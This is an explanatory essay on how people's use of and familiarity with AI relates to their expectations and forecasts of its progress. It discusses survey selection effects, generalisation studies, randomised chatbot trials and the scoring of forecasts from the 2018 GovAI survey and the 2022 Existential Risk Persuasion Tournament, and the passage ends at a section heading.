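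Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to using AI, because they were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at what it does. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain the result. Being receptive to using AI is different from expecting it to advance, and the two may even go with opposite levels of knowledge. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people with higher test scores were more likely to expect advanced AI.

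### Generalising to tasks they haven't tried

Nobody can test AI on everything, so people have to guess at most of what it can do from a few examples. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the "human generalization function". They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question $x$ correctly. They then showed them the model's answer to another question, $x'$, and asked again. The change in belief is

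$$\Delta(x \mid x') = b(x \mid x') - b(x)$$

where $b(x)$ is the first estimate and $b(x \mid x')$ is the second. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these pairs, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and economics to logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change how well people expected it to answer the other. Seeing it answer a question about a sitcom, for example, doesn't affect what people expect of its arithmetic. A small language model trained on people's responses could often predict which pairs would change their expectations. It also predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's expectations more often than a right one (46% of the time, compared with 32%). Someone who sees one success and one failure may therefore end up with a lower opinion of AI than they started with.

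People's guesses followed a sensible pattern that didn't match the models' actual strengths. After Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly tracked which positions three people played in a football match, people became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question, but it got that question wrong.

A more capable model can be worse for a user who generalises badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, and so get wrong answers to single-variable problems they would not have given to the first model.

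They tested this idea on eight models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. For a user who gives AI any question it seems more likely than not to get right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

This last result deserves less weight than the rest. The 99% score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and it implies that people gave GPT-4 a roughly 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. This difference could easily be chance, since the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. It seems clearer that people couldn't tell where either model would fail. The beliefs also came from the model of human generalisation, not directly from people, and the AI systems are now about three years old or more.

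People make bad guesses about AI partly because they expect a system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people hold this expectation even after they have seen evidence against it. The same expectation is reasonable for human test-takers, because a student who can do calculus can nearly always add.

Dreyfuss and Raux propose a related explanation in *Human Learning about AI*, which first circulated in 2024. They argue that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People therefore conclude that AI is bad at most things when it fails at something easy for humans, and good at most things when it succeeds at something hard. Laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot supported this. In the field experiment, potential users lost more trust after seeing unhelpful answers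 that were further from what a person would expect to hear, even though these were no more informative about the chatbot's quality than its other unhelpful answers.

Kelly and colleagues' data from November 2026 show that how hard people find a task can be a very poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. They compared people and models on 19 kinds of simple question, and the kinds people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but harder for the models. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had failed, so the correlation is probably weaker for everyday tasks.

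The same exam shows how a user can see a very capable model make a silly mistake. Recent AI systems have performed at gold-medal level in a world programming final. Yet when Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, the top five models averaged only 85.8%, although all five could answer at least one version of every question.

If someone asks GPT-6.2 Astra 30 different questions of this kind, a 2.2% failure rate makes the chance of at least one wrong answer $1 - 0.978^{30}$, or about 49%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 31.3% of the time, so a mistake is more likely than not within two questions. About half of the people who ask GPT-6.2 Astra 30 questions could therefore see one of the world's best models miscount coffee mugs, and if Dreyfuss and Raux are right, many of them would conclude too much from the mistake.

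A simple mistake is evidence of which model a user has. A user who thought they were equally likely to have Astra or Flash-Lite should be about 93% sure that it was Flash-Lite after one wrong answer. But the mistake doesn't justify a confident guess about other tasks, or even about the same task with different wording. When one of the top 12 models failed any of a group of four similar questions, it usually failed only one.

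### Comparing AI with how it used to be

To see a trend, a person needs a view of AI's past as well as its present. But the tasks they try and the model they use have probably changed in the meantime. A user's overall success rate at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_i w_{i,t}\; p_i(m_t)$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the share of their requests that are of type $i$, and $p_i(m_t)$ is the chance that their current model, $m_t$, handles that type well. $R_t$ can fall while the model gets better at everything. In a made-up case, 90% of a user's requests are easy and 10% are hard, and the model handles 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The user is happy 83% of the time. A year later, the new model handles 97% and 60%, but the user has become more ambitious and half of their requests are hard. They are now happy 78.5% of the time and might conclude that AI has got worse.

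Something like this may help explain Gallup's finding that fewer Americans than before thought AI outperformed people in several areas, despite large improvements in the systems. The tasks people use AI for do change. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests to 21% in about two years, though new users with different needs could account for some of that shift. Some developers in METR's second trial also said coding agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted.

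Steady progress can be too small for one person to notice. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 14.3% of single tries on Kelly and colleagues' questions, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, failed 6.6%, less than half as many. But a user would have to test each model on about 240 of these questions and keep score to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Most people would just remember that both models made mistakes.

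Progress can also seem sudden. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that Karpathy was still dismissive of AI agents in October 2025. Three months later he was programming mostly in English, because the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right finishes a 20-step job only 12% of the time, while one with a 99% chance finishes it 82% of the time. Someone who checks only whether the job got done would see a sudden improvement, and someone who tried agents in October and never returned would have missed it.

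### Extending the trend

METR's survey of technical workers is a rare case where people gave past, present and future estimates on one scale. They estimated how much more valuable AI made their work, where 2 means twice as valuable. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

These workers' median forecast for 2027 was a gain of 2.5, which implies that progress will slow down. The gain would reach 2.7 if it kept growing by the same amount each year, and about 3.1 if it kept growing by the same percentage. This group, at least, was cautious about the coming year, though people who use AI heavily at work are often said to get carried away by recent progress. The median may also reflect a preference for round numbers, and workers could expect AI to improve quickly while doubting that their job would benefit.

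The past estimate is the weakest of the three. Respondents recalled a gain of 30% for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the trial measured time and involved different people, but they make it hard to trust anyone's memory of how useful AI was. If AI was no help in March 2025 and the 2026 estimate is right, equal yearly increases would give a multiplier of 3 for 2027, not 2.7. If respondents overstated both the past and present multipliers by the same percentage, the growth rate would be unchanged.

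METR also doubts the present estimates. It examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Estimates were higher among heavier users, and lowest among METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about AI.

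### Two accurate users with opposite forecasts

Two people can forecast AI progress from their own records without making a mistake and still disagree by years. For example, a stock clerk might use a free chatbot to read delivery notes and count boxes in photos, while a programmer uses a paid coding agent. Each keeps a list of 20 typical tasks, tests AI on all of them every December, and wants to know when it will manage 19 of them.

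| | December 2025 | December 2026 | 19 of 20, if the yearly gain stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock clerk | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | December 2030 |
| Programmer | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 | May 2027 |

Both would tell a pollster that AI can now do three-quarters of what they need, so a question about perceived ability would not distinguish them, even though their timelines are more than three years apart.

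The gap depends on how they extend the trend. Success rates usually level off as they approach 100%, so it may be better to assume that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by the same percentage each year. The odds are now 15 to 5, or 3, and the target is 19 to 1. The number of years left is

$$\frac{\ln 19 - \ln 3}{\ln 3 - \ln o}$$

where $o$ is the odds a year ago. For the clerk, $o$ was 14/6 and the answer is 7.3 years, which means spring 2034. For the programmer, $o$ was 6/14 and the answer is just under a year, which means November 2027. The gap has grown to more than six years, and neither person has misremembered anything.

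The clerk's date is also very sensitive to a single task. If one lucky answer in 2025 had been wrong, leaving AI with 13 tasks instead of 14, the straight-line forecast would have moved from 2030 to 2028. The free chatbot may also have run on a similar model in both years, in which case the clerk measured what one company gives away, not how fast AI is improving. The programmer's date is less sensitive to a single task, but it covers only programming.

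The better record to use depends on the question. High-level machine intelligence covers almost all economically relevant tasks, so its date depends on the tasks where AI improves most slowly, and the programmer would be wrong to assume that AI will get better at counting boxes as fast as it has at coding. The clerk's record is nearly useless for forecasting when AI will write most software. The two questions may be linked, because coding agents that speed up AI research could also lead to better models for the clerk, but the strength of that link can't be judged from either list of 20 tasks.

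## Whether using AI changes expectations or enthusiasts simply use it more

Heavy users of AI are more optimistic about it than non-users, but that gap could exist even if using AI had never changed anyone's mind. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 400 of them technology enthusiasts. Of the enthusiasts, 75% use AI and 70% expect it to bring great change. Of the other 600, 25% use AI and 30% expect great change. Using AI doesn't affect expectations in this town, so within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to expect great change.

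A pollster who asks only about use and expectations would get these results:

| | Enthusiasts | Others | Total | Expect great change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 150 | 450 | 57% |
| Non-users | 100 | 450 | 550 | 37% |

The gap of about 20 points comes entirely from selection, a difference between users and non-users that existed before either group used AI. In general, the gap is the sum of two parts:

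$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{user}]}_{\text{effect of use}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{user}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid \text{non-user}]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Here $Y_1$ is what a person expects if they use AI, and $Y_0$ is what the same person would expect if they didn't. A poll can't separate the two parts because it can't measure what users would have expected without AI.

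Selection can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. If using AI made every user in the town 10 points less likely to expect great change, 47% of users would still expect it, compared with 37% of non-users, and the pollster would probably conclude that using AI raises expectations.

In the version where use has no effect, AI might spread until 90% of enthusiasts and 60% of the others use it. The share of users who expect great change would then fall from 57% to 50%, and the share of non-users from 37% to 36%. Nobody has changed their mind, and the share for the whole town stays at 46%, but both groups seem less enthusiastic about AI. This happens because the new users were, as a group, more likely to expect great change than the average non-user but less likely than the average user, so their move lowered both averages.

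### Trends over time

The weakest evidence on whether use changes expectations comes from tracking how use and opinion change together over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey run with Bentley University. In 2026, 70% of US adults said they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Over the past year, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% among all adults and from 36% to 47% among those under 30.

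In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. Opinion then improved for two years before it worsened, so a steady rise in familiarity can't explain both changes by itself. Other possible causes include more capable models, news about layoffs and arguments over data centres. The people who became more negative also may not be the ones who learned more about AI.

In the same survey, Americans' view of AI's abilities improved while their outlook on jobs worsened. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI does worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. The share who think it does better hardly changed, except for homework help, where it rose from 26% to 29%. Over the past year, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% to 79%.

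AI companies have drawn a more positive conclusion from the same kind of evidence. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025) presented a survey of 21,000 people in 21 countries, in which AI use had risen ten points to 48% and attitudes had become more positive. Walker is a senior executive at Google, which sells AI and paid for the survey, conducted with the polling firm Ipsos. A later Google survey gave this argument less support. Chatbot use in the US had risen from 29% to 40% in a year, but only 33% of Americans were more excited about AI than concerned. In Mexico, use rose by 23 points and 69% were excited. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped, while reported use kept rising.

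Data on how timelines change over time are much rarer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports a repeated US survey, found that between 2021 and 2023 people came to expect sentient AI sooner. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so using chatbots may have shortened timelines, but reading about them would explain the change equally well.

### Differences between countries

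Gallup has also compared countries in a survey run with Microsoft that will eventually cover 140 of them. In the first 37, optimism generally outweighed concern, but Western countries were unusually worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

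Most of these optimists can't have learned their optimism from using AI. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) says that on average 57% of respondents had never used it. (Gault describes the other 43% as daily users, but since the two figures add up to 100%, they are almost certainly people who have used AI at least once.)

Gallup found two patterns that seem to contradict each other. People who used AI often tended to trust it more and worry about it less. Yet wealthy Western countries, where many people use AI daily, were among the most worried, with the Netherlands, Canada and the UK near the top. Both can be true, as two invented countries with equal populations show:

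| | Share who use AI | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Country B | 20% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

Users are 20 points less worried than non-users in both countries, but the country with more users is 18 points more worried overall. Inferring from the last column that AI use makes people anxious would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. Pooling the two countries also hides most of the 20-point difference, since 44% of users and 46% of non-users worry.

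Countries also differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people who already live with a lot of stress may bring that mood to questions about AI. Some questions count only people who have heard of AI, and in a country where few have, those people are unusual. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that awareness and use of AI vary so much between countries that a question that is clear in one can confuse people in another.

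The questions a survey asks can also change the overall picture. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a separate Pew survey, also of 37 countries and published the same month, that found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. Neither survey shows how using AI affects people's views. Diego-Rosell called causality "the biggest unanswered question", since experience may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

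### Comparing users with similar non-users

Researchers can remove some of the selection effect by comparing users with similar non-users. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) does this with a Pew survey from August 2024, adjusting for age, gender, race, education, income, region, political ideology and whether people live in a metropolitan area. After these adjustments, users of generative AI still had about 1.7 times the odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's impact. If 15% of non-users gave a positive answer, for example, about 23% of similar users would. The difference was slightly larger than the one between men and women.

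Demographics therefore don't explain the whole gap, but the paper acknowledges that earlier optimism still could. Adjusting for age and income removes selection only if enthusiasm depends on age and income. If enthusiasts in the imaginary town were equally common in every age and income group, the adjusted gap would still be about 20 points, all of it due to selection.

Older research on autonomous systems has the same weakness, but it helps to separate the two explanations by comparing AI use with knowledge of AI. In 2020, 1,000 US adults in the Cooperative Election Study answered questions about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and autonomous cyber defence. Researchers scored their familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, using both their reported use and a test of their knowledge. High familiarity was associated with 9% more support than low familiarity for self-driving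 vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, but there was no clear difference for weapons. Reported use accounted for these results. Tested knowledge had no significant link with support for any of the four technologies, though the questions may have been too hard to measure it well.

In the same survey, 42% of people who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic supported self-driving vehicles, compared with over 60% of people who had. The researchers thought that passengers who already let a stranger drive them would find it easier to let a computer do it, which would be an effect of experience. But people who try new apps may already like new technology, in which case the gap would again reflect selection.

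People without a driving licence also depend on other drivers, but not because they chose to try a new app, so they can help distinguish these explanations. They supported self-driving vehicles only slightly more than licence holders did (2.52 against 2.37 on a four-point scale), and the difference wasn't significant. This suggests that liking new technology explains a good part of the ride-hailing result. But only 123 people had no licence, and some of them may have health problems that affect how useful they'd find a self-driving car.

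### Following people as they use AI more

Asking people before and after they start using AI avoids comparing enthusiasts with everyone else. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at one German campus three times over about six months. They asked respondents to rate, on an eight-point scale, how much AI influences people's work and private lives now and how much it will in two to five years.

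| | Wave 1 (21 people) | Wave 2 (36 people) | Wave 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Influence on work now | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Influence on work in 2–5 years | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Influence on private life now | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Influence on private life in 2–5 years | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

In the study by Hümmer and colleagues, daily AI use nearly doubled, but people didn't come to expect a larger impact. Their expectations for work, initially the highest, fell slightly, by 0.3 points. Hümmer and colleagues think experience made people more realistic, which is plausible, but the study is too small to support it. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the true change could easily have been a rise.

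The sample also changed between waves, as some people dropped out and others joined. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, and the number of people who used AI only weekly fell from eight in the first wave to zero in the last. Some of those eight may have become daily users, while others may have lost interest in AI and stopped taking the survey. If many of them dropped out, their departure explains part of the rise in daily use, and the last wave is missing the people who were least impressed with AI.

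*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which surveyed researchers before and after they worked with generative AI, reached a similar conclusion. Afterward, participants saw more practical uses for it but had more modest expectations about its efficiency and how easily they could fit it into their work. Experience corrected expectations less in METR's 2025 trial, where developers whom AI had slowed down lowered their estimate of its benefit only slightly after finishing their tasks.

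A study that surveys the same people twice may still not measure a change in their expectations. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) matched the answers of staff at a US state transport department before and after an eight-week pilot of Microsoft's Copilot. The first survey asked how useful they thought Copilot would be, and the second asked how useful it was. Comparing the answers shows whether Copilot was as useful as staff expected, but not whether they now expect more or less from future AI. Before-and-after studies also can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of other events during the study, such as the release of a better model.

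### Nanotechnology and the familiarity hypothesis

Almost twenty years ago, researchers had a similar argument about nanotechnology, which makes things at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls found that the few people who knew about it mostly liked it. Many observers concluded that everyone else would like it too once they had heard more, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Nanotechnology*, 2008).

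Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the idea on about 1,850 US adults in December 2006. Roughly 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read a paragraph about its possible benefits and another about its possible risks. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater.

People who read only the definition showed the usual pattern. Of those who had already heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits were greater than the risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But those who had heard more were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography. Knowing about nanotechnology can't have made them less afraid of mad cow disease, so some other trait probably made them both less worried in general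 and more likely to read about new science.

Pollsters could easily copy this check for AI. If heavy chatbot users were also less worried about nuclear power and genetically modified food, part of their optimism about AI would come from a general lack of worry. If they were less worried only about AI, that explanation would no longer work, but selection would still be possible because some people are enthusiastic about AI in particular.

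The experiment then showed what information does. On a four-point scale where higher scores mean greater benefits, the averages were:

| | Definition only | Benefits and risks too |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

In this study, individualists put more weight on personal freedom and markets, and communitarians put more weight on the needs of the group. Reading extra information about nanotechnology's benefits and risks made individualists more positive and communitarians more negative, so the overall average barely moved. People who had known little about nanotechnology averaged 2.51 with or without that information, so it closed none of the gap with people who already knew about nanotechnology, who averaged 3.23 with only the definition. *Cultural cognition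 of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, the published version of the study, found no support for the familiarity hypothesis.

The evidence that information didn't make people more positive overall is stronger than the evidence that it divided them. The shifts within groups were at most 0.16 points in the table, and Braman and colleagues used a lenient significance test that looked only for changes in the direction they had predicted.

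It's also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots. Two paragraphs about nanotechnology give readers nothing to check, so they have to fall back on their values, whereas someone who uses a chatbot to plan a budget can see whether the sums add up. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the possible effects of news and public information campaigns about AI than to the effects of using it. It is also a reason to look beyond averages, since AI use could make some people more hopeful and others more fearful without changing the average.

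### Giving people access to AI

The most direct way to measure the effect of use is an experiment that gives some people AI and compares them with others. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a randomised workplace trial of AI coding tools. At the start, developers who had never tried the tools were sceptical. After three weeks, average agreement with the statement "I like using AI coding tools" had risen from 2.72 to 3.61, while beliefs about how other people use the tools stayed about the same. The rise is a before-and-after comparison of developers, so it doesn't use the trial's random assignment.

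Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared two groups in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. In summer 2024, they asked 89 US adults to use a chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day for five weeks, mostly to talk about personal problems, stress or health. Another 60 carried on as usual. The table shows how much each group's average rating changed.

| | Asked to use a chatbot | Carried on as usual | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
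|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to AI | +61% | +28% | 33 (2 to 64) |
| Empathy seen in AI | +35% | +9% | 26 (11 to 41) |
| Positive attitudes to AI in general | +2% | −1% | 3 (−1 to 7) |

Five weeks of daily chats changed how people felt about the chatbot far more than how they felt about AI in general. The confidence interval for the effect on general attitudes still includes a meaningful effect, up to about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, or a third of a standard deviation. By a rough conversion, heavy users and non-users in the Annenberg surveys differ in outlook by one-third to two-thirds of a standard deviation. Using AI could therefore explain anywhere from none to much of that gap.

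The trial may also understate the effect of AI use on beginners. Chandra and colleagues mostly recruited people who had already tried a chatbot, and the comparison group could keep using AI, so the experiment measured the effect of additional use rather than first use. People also learn little about whether AI can write software or do research by talking to it about stress. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

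For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants again a year later. The group that had been asked to use a chatbot averaged 3.71 for positive attitudes to AI and the other group averaged 3.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups were free to use AI during that year, so any early difference could have faded because the comparison group caught up.

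Participants became less positive on average, falling from 3.90 to 3.65, and only 30% became more positive. Scores on a scale of negative attitudes also fell, but researchers often score that scale in reverse, so it's unclear whether people had fewer worries or more. The study had no comparison group that avoided AI all year, so it can't show whether use, news or something else caused the decline.

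The follow-up also offers some support for the idea that some people stay enthusiastic about AI. Suh and colleagues measured how motivated people were to use AI before the experiment, just after it and a year later. The average rose from 2.13 to 2.36 on a four-point scale during the experiment, then fell back to 2.17 a year later. But the people who were most motivated at the start mostly remained so at the end (a correlation of 0.73). Enthusiasm that lasts this long could easily shape both who uses AI and what they expect from it.

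### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments asked people when they expect AI to reach human level, and there doesn't seem to be a published one that did. A good test would start with people who don't use AI, ask for their timelines, and offer a random half of them a free subscription to one of the best models. Some people would ignore the offer, and some of those who didn't get it would start using AI anyway. Comparing actual users with non-users would bring selection straight back, so researchers would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, then scale up the difference:

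$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no offer}}}{\bar{U}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{U}_{\text{no offer}}}$$

In this formula, $\bar{Y}$ is the share of a group who expect human-level AI within ten years, and $\bar{U}$ is the share who use AI. Suppose 50% of people with the offer use AI and 44% expect human-level AI by then, compared with 10% and 40% of people without the offer. The offer raised use by 40 percentage points and expectations by 4, so the effect of use is 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 percentage points. This works only if the offer changes expectations through use alone. A free subscription could also change them by leading people to follow AI news more closely.

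Such a trial would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference, researchers would need about 2,400 people in each group, more than 30 times as many as Chandra and colleagues had in total. The result would also apply only to people whose decision to use AI depended on the offer. Many of the non-users who told Pew they were "not at all likely" to start using chatbots would probably turn down a free subscription, so the trial would not show how using AI would affect their expectations.

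## Whether familiar people have forecast AI more accurately

Nobody has shown that lay people who use AI or have studied it predict its progress better than other lay people. In recent years, forecasts of fast progress have often been closer to the truth than cautious ones. The people who made them may have understood AI better, or they may always expect new technology to arrive quickly and happened to be right about AI.

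To test properly whether familiarity with AI goes with more accurate forecasts, researchers must ask questions whose answers can be checked later, record the forecasts before those answers are known, measure how familiar each person is with AI, and compare the accuracy of familiar and unfamiliar people. No published study appears to do all four with lay people, although several do two or three.

### Near misses from 2025 and 2026

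In late 2024, the forecasting group Sage ran a survey asking people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It had five questions about benchmarks, four about the categories OpenAI uses to rate dangerous abilities, one about revenue and one about how much the public would care about AI, according to a participant's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Sage has since recorded the outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that most participants came through posts on X and a newsletter from AI Digest. They tended to be early in their careers, to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI are already familiar with it, so the survey can't show how accurate unfamiliar people would have been.

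*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people with similar expertise the same evidence it gave GPT-4o about 100 AI-related advances. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5%. But many of the events had happened before the study recruited anyone, so the researchers told participants to skip any event they recognised. People who follow AI closely would recognise more events than others, which would leave them with a harder set of questions. The method works for comparing people with a model, but it would be unfair for comparing familiar people with unfamiliar ones.

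### Scoring the 2018 forecasts

The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey recorded whether people had a technical degree and how likely they thought high-level machine intelligence was by 2028. That deadline is more than a year away, but we can treat each group's mean as a single forecast and work out how accurate it would be whether or not high-level machine intelligence arrives by then.

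| | Technical degree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast for 2028 | 48% | 55% |
| Brier score if the milestone arrives | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so the graduates will score better than the non-graduates unless machines meet the deadline. Anyone who thinks the milestone is more than 51.5% likely, which is halfway between the two means, should expect the non-graduates to score better.

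Using the means makes both groups look better than their members. If $p_i$ is one person's forecast, $\bar{p}$ is the group's mean and $o$ is the outcome (1 or 0), the average score of the group's $n$ members is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 = (\bar{p} - o)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The last term is the variance of the forecasts within the group. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, this term would add about 0.06 to the group's score. The middle half of the forecasts covered the same range in both groups, so the term is probably similar for each and shouldn't change which group scores better.

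The survey also asked about 2038 and 2068, which could make the result seem stronger than it is. If the milestone arrives by 2028, non-graduates will have beaten graduates on all three dates (0.20 to 0.27, 0.08 to 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.10), but a single event will have settled all three questions.

One event can't show calibration either, because either outcome is compatible with forecasts of both 48% and 55%. If events of this kind happened 55% of the time, a study would need about 400 of them for an 80% chance of showing that 48% was too low. The events would also have to be independent, and AI milestones usually aren't, because one new model can pass several at once.

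### Fast forecasts in a fast period

A group that always predicts fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast. Imagine two groups that each forecast whether AI will reach ten milestones. The first group can't tell easy milestones from hard ones and gives 80% to all of them. The second can tell them apart perfectly but is far too cautious, so it gives 50% to the ones AI will reach and 10% to the ones it won't. Their average Brier scores would be:

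| | Always says 80% | Says 50% or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast period (AI reaches 8 of 10) | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Slow period (AI reaches 3 of 10) | 0.46 | 0.08 |

In the fast period, the first group forecasts more accurately despite knowing nothing about which milestones AI will reach. A researcher with data only from that period might conclude that the first group understood AI better. To test this, the researcher would also need data from a slow period, questions about another technology, or questions on which "faster" is sometimes the wrong answer.

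### Results of the 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a real example because it included technologies that advanced faster than people expected and others that advanced more slowly. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were very accurate) and experts in fields such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known outcomes.

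Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
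| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts average a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but still thought each outcome unlikely.

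Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

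With only a few questions, and mostly different people as the AI and climate experts, the results don't establish that experts in general are too optimistic about their own field. But if the tournament had asked only about AI, the experts would have looked like clearly better forecasters.

The tournament also had a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes both superforecasters and experts as substantially better than this group.

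This gap is weak evidence that knowing about AI helps. The superforecasters qualified through their track records on mostly geopolitical questions, not their knowledge of AI, and they beat the public by about as much as the experts did. Forecasting skill, effort or the chance to argue with other participants could explain the whole gap. The 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate, so the gap doesn't measure accuracy on AI alone.

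Individually, even the tournament's participants did no better than an algorithm that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, but assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts of the AI benchmarks.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their views about long-term risks. So even if people familiar with AI turned out to be better at predicting next year's benchmarks, it wouldn't follow that their predictions for 2050 deserve more trust.

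### Experts and the public in LEAP

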